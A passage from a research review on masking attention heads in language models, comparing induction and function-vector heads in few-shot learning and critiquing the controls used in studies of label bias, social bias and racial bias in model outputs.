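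A mask of this size can also raise accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues' fixed mask did. It contains eight heads, nearly as many as Crosbie and Shutova's smaller mask in Llama-3-8B. The choice of heads clearly matters, although the two studies used different models. There is also some conflicting evidence on the letter tasks, where Doan and colleagues report that masking the three strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B helped. Crosbie and Shutova don't show how often the model gave each label, so an accuracy near 50% could come from random guessing or from a label bias, with the model answering "Foo" every time.

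*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more drastic test, which set the outputs of all induction heads to zero in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, and the largest did much worse than before. Masking the same number of other heads had little effect.

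### Induction heads or function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt concluded instead that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads much as Crosbie and Shutova did, and they identified function-vector heads with the shuffled-answer test that Wang and colleagues later used.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate groups. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, so a mask based on induction scores can easily include heads that also carry function vectors.

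Yin and Steinhardt therefore masked induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They used ten demonstrations and tested on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, masking the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as masking random ones, while masking the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. When they did not spare the function-vector heads, masking induction heads did more damage than masking random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova's results, so the two studies differ mainly in how they explain the damage.

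Suppose that masking ten induction heads lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, and that 17 of those points come from two heads that also rank among the top function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova's method would attribute all 20 points to induction. Yin and Steinhardt's method would leave those two heads unmasked, so the measured loss would be only about three points.

Yin and Steinhardt give two other reasons why earlier studies credited induction heads, but neither seems to apply to Crosbie and Shutova. The first is the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads do matter more on this measure in all but the smallest models. Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy instead. The second is model size, since the gap between the two kinds of head is narrower in smaller models, but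 Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any of the 12.

That leaves the overlap between the groups, and perhaps the tasks, as possible explanations. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks have answers the model already knows, such as a capital or a translation, so it only has to recognise the task. A model that must learn what "Foo" means has to look the answer up in the prompt. Their selection method may also favour function-vector heads, because they chose these heads for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads only for where they attend.

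The boundary between the groups depends partly on how they are defined. Feucht and colleagues cite work that treats function-vector heads as a symbolic kind of induction head. Gao and Gao describe their label-reading heads as induction heads that match classes instead of tokens. A test on random tokens could miss such heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads with the highest induction scores suppress label reading, and masking them raised the margin by about 1.

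In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads. Strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found no induction heads that had first behaved like function-vector heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduces their main result in an ordinary model, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some layers several times. In all three, masking function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than masking induction heads did. When many heads were masked, however, the other two models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so the effect of masking also depends on the architecture.

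The most dangerous heads to mask are probably those that contribute to label bias and are also function-vector heads. None of the label-bias studies reports how many of its masked heads are in both groups. Measuring this overlap would take little work and would help predict which masks do harm on other tasks.

### A correlation that an intervention overturned

Masking attention heads can change a bias score even if those heads have little to do with the bias. Alam (2026) examined this problem in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, in the context of research on social bias, such as calling men more trustworthy than women. Social bias is a different phenomenon from label bias, and Alam notes that UniBias shares only the word "bias" with it. But the methods are similar, since both kinds of research score heads, select some and mask them.

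Alam tested a method that prompts a model to choose between two social groups, labels each response as fair or unfair, and selects heads that score highly on unfair responses but not on fair ones. Fair responses, which decline to choose, tended to be longer, so Alam scored the heads again by comparing long responses with short ones, regardless of fairness. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.95. Several further checks also suggested that the method had found heads that respond to length.

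Alam ruled this out with an experiment that asked the same 60 questions with four prompts, including one that asked for a short answer and one that asked for a detailed explanation. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data had lacked. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores. Across all answers, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation, so the original correlation had come mostly from differences between prompts.

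The experiment didn't show that the heads measure bias either. Almost every short answer counted as unfair named one of the two groups, and almost every fair one named neither. These data therefore can't show whether the scores reflect unfairness or just the presence of a group's name.

Alam then masked the ten selected heads and, for comparison, ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Before masking, 76% of Qwen's classifiable answers were unfair. Masking the selected heads changed that share by about one percentage point, while masking the random sets gave shares from 64% to 100%. A comparison with only one random set would therefore have depended heavily on which set was drawn.

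The number of random sets limits how strong a conclusion can be. If the selected heads are no different from random ones, the chance that they give the best result among $n$ random sets is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This is 50% with one random set, 9% with ten and 5% with nineteen.

Only one mask seemed to reduce unfairness. It was applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using heads chosen by a slightly different scoring method, and it lowered the unfair share from 71% to 58%. But 25 of the 80 answers could no longer be classified as fair or unfair, so the 58% is 32 of the remaining 55. Counting the 25 unusable answers as fair would have lowered the share to 40% and made damage to the model's output look like further improvement.

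To check that the experiment could detect a real effect, Alam masked heads that scored highly on fair responses but not on unfair ones. Across the two models, this turned 21 fair answers into unfair ones and no unfair answers into fair ones. The audit's limits include choosing heads with 60 questions, where the original method used 2,516, and using compressed versions of both models. It's good evidence that this way of selecting heads can mislead, but it doesn't show that social bias isn't located in attention heads.

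### Pruning for racial bias

A fix can also work where researchers developed it and fail elsewhere. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer for a product, such as a car, and changed only the seller's name. When the name was typical of Black Americans, the model's suggested offers were lower by an average of 0.59 standard deviations.

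They removed components that ranked highly for Black-associated names but not for white-associated ones. They chose these components on the same product, on the nine other products, or on questions about services, activities and finance. They then measured the gap that remained for purchases:

| Components chosen on | Neurons removed | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
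| Other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other kinds of question | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons chosen on questions about the same product eliminated the gap, but pruning neurons chosen on other kinds of question removed only about 37% of it. Pruning heads chosen on those other questions made almost no difference. The model kept giving plausible prices, with at least 98% of its answers inside the original range, so broken output doesn't explain why the gap shrank.

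Ma and colleagues conclude that much of the bias is specific to its context, but part of the decline may be due to removing fewer components. To find general components, they kept only those selected for all nine prompts, which left the fewest to remove. A fairer comparison would remove the same number each time. The neurons selected for a purchase question and for another kind of question overlapped by 12 to 16%, but some overlap would occur by chance because each selection covers at least 5% of the neurons.

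The fixed UniBias mask lost much less of its effect on new tasks, possibly because its test prompts had a similar form, with a demonstration for each class and the answer at the end. A head that favours the last label can act the same way in all of these prompts. A bias that depends on what a name suggests about prices may be less likely to carry over to school fees.

### Controls in the label-bias studies

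Only some of the label-bias studies compared their masks with random components. The table includes the main fixes and two related masking experiments.

| Study | What it masked or changed | Result | Result with random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Five false induction heads, half the labels wrong | Closed 15.1% of the accuracy gap | Widened it by 16.5% |
| Ali and colleagues | Copying neurons in GPT2-Small, uppercase task | 24% to 53% accuracy | 24% to 34% |
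| Gao and Gao | 24 brakes in Qwen3-4B | Margin up 1.39 | Margin up 0.22 |
| Jiao, Wang and Hu | Heads sensitive to a wrong example | Up to 11% better | Worse |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Twelve label-reading heads | 29.1% less majority effect in Llama-7B | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Biased heads and MLP vectors in Llama-2-7B | Accuracy up 3.4 points | Not reported |

Masking random components has a substantial effect of its own, so comparing only with the unmasked model can understate or overstate what the selected components do. Gao and Gao have the most careful controls here, because they drew random heads from the same layers as the selected heads and tested every set on new prompts.

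The missing comparison with random components matters most for UniBias, because its grid search tries many masks and might find one that balances the output even if the components were random. A proper control would try the same number of masks on random components. For the fixed mask, it would be enough to mask eight random heads from layers 16, 18, 19 and 25, repeating the draw at least nineteen times.

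Some label-bias studies used experiments to separate competing explanations, as Alam recommends. For example, both Zhou and colleagues and Yu and Ananiadou changed the order of the demonstrations to test for recency. The evidence is weaker where researchers only observed a correlation, as with the summed MLP scores in Llama-2-7B and the heads that attend to "No".

Broken output is harder to notice in label-bias research than in Alam's experiment. Most of these studies compare only the scores of the label words, so even a model that would write nonsense always gives a valid answer. A damaged model can also look unbiased, because if it ignores the prompt and answers at random, its answers are balanced and don't depend on the order of the demonstrations. Researchers can guard against this by reporting accuracy and by checking the total probability of the label words, which should fall if the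 model no longer recognises the task.

Masking also can't show that the selected components are enough to produce the behaviour. Gao and Gao tested this by keeping only the heads they had identified. With 79 heads, Qwen3-4B kept about 60% of its margin. With 189 heads, including those for meaningful labels, the margin was higher than in the intact model, while random sets of the same size did much worse than the intact model. The higher margin is partly a reason for caution, because it means the test removed heads that normally oppose the answer, and a set of heads can be enough to classify correctly without reproducing the model's biases.

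A few strong heads cannot replace the others either. When Gao and Gao doubled the output of three label-reading heads in Qwen, the margin rose by 0.40. Masking seventeen other label-reading heads lowered it by 0.89, and amplifying the three heads fourfold recovered only about half of that loss. Amplifying them eightfold made things worse. The seventeen heads seem to carry information that the three lack, so a fix that adjusts only the strongest heads may miss part of the bias.

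Even careful tests depend on details that are easy to get wrong. Gao and Gao's first version of the test that keeps only selected heads mixed prompts with different label words when calculating the replacement outputs, which shifted the margin by up to 1 in either direction. That is larger than many of the effects these studies report.
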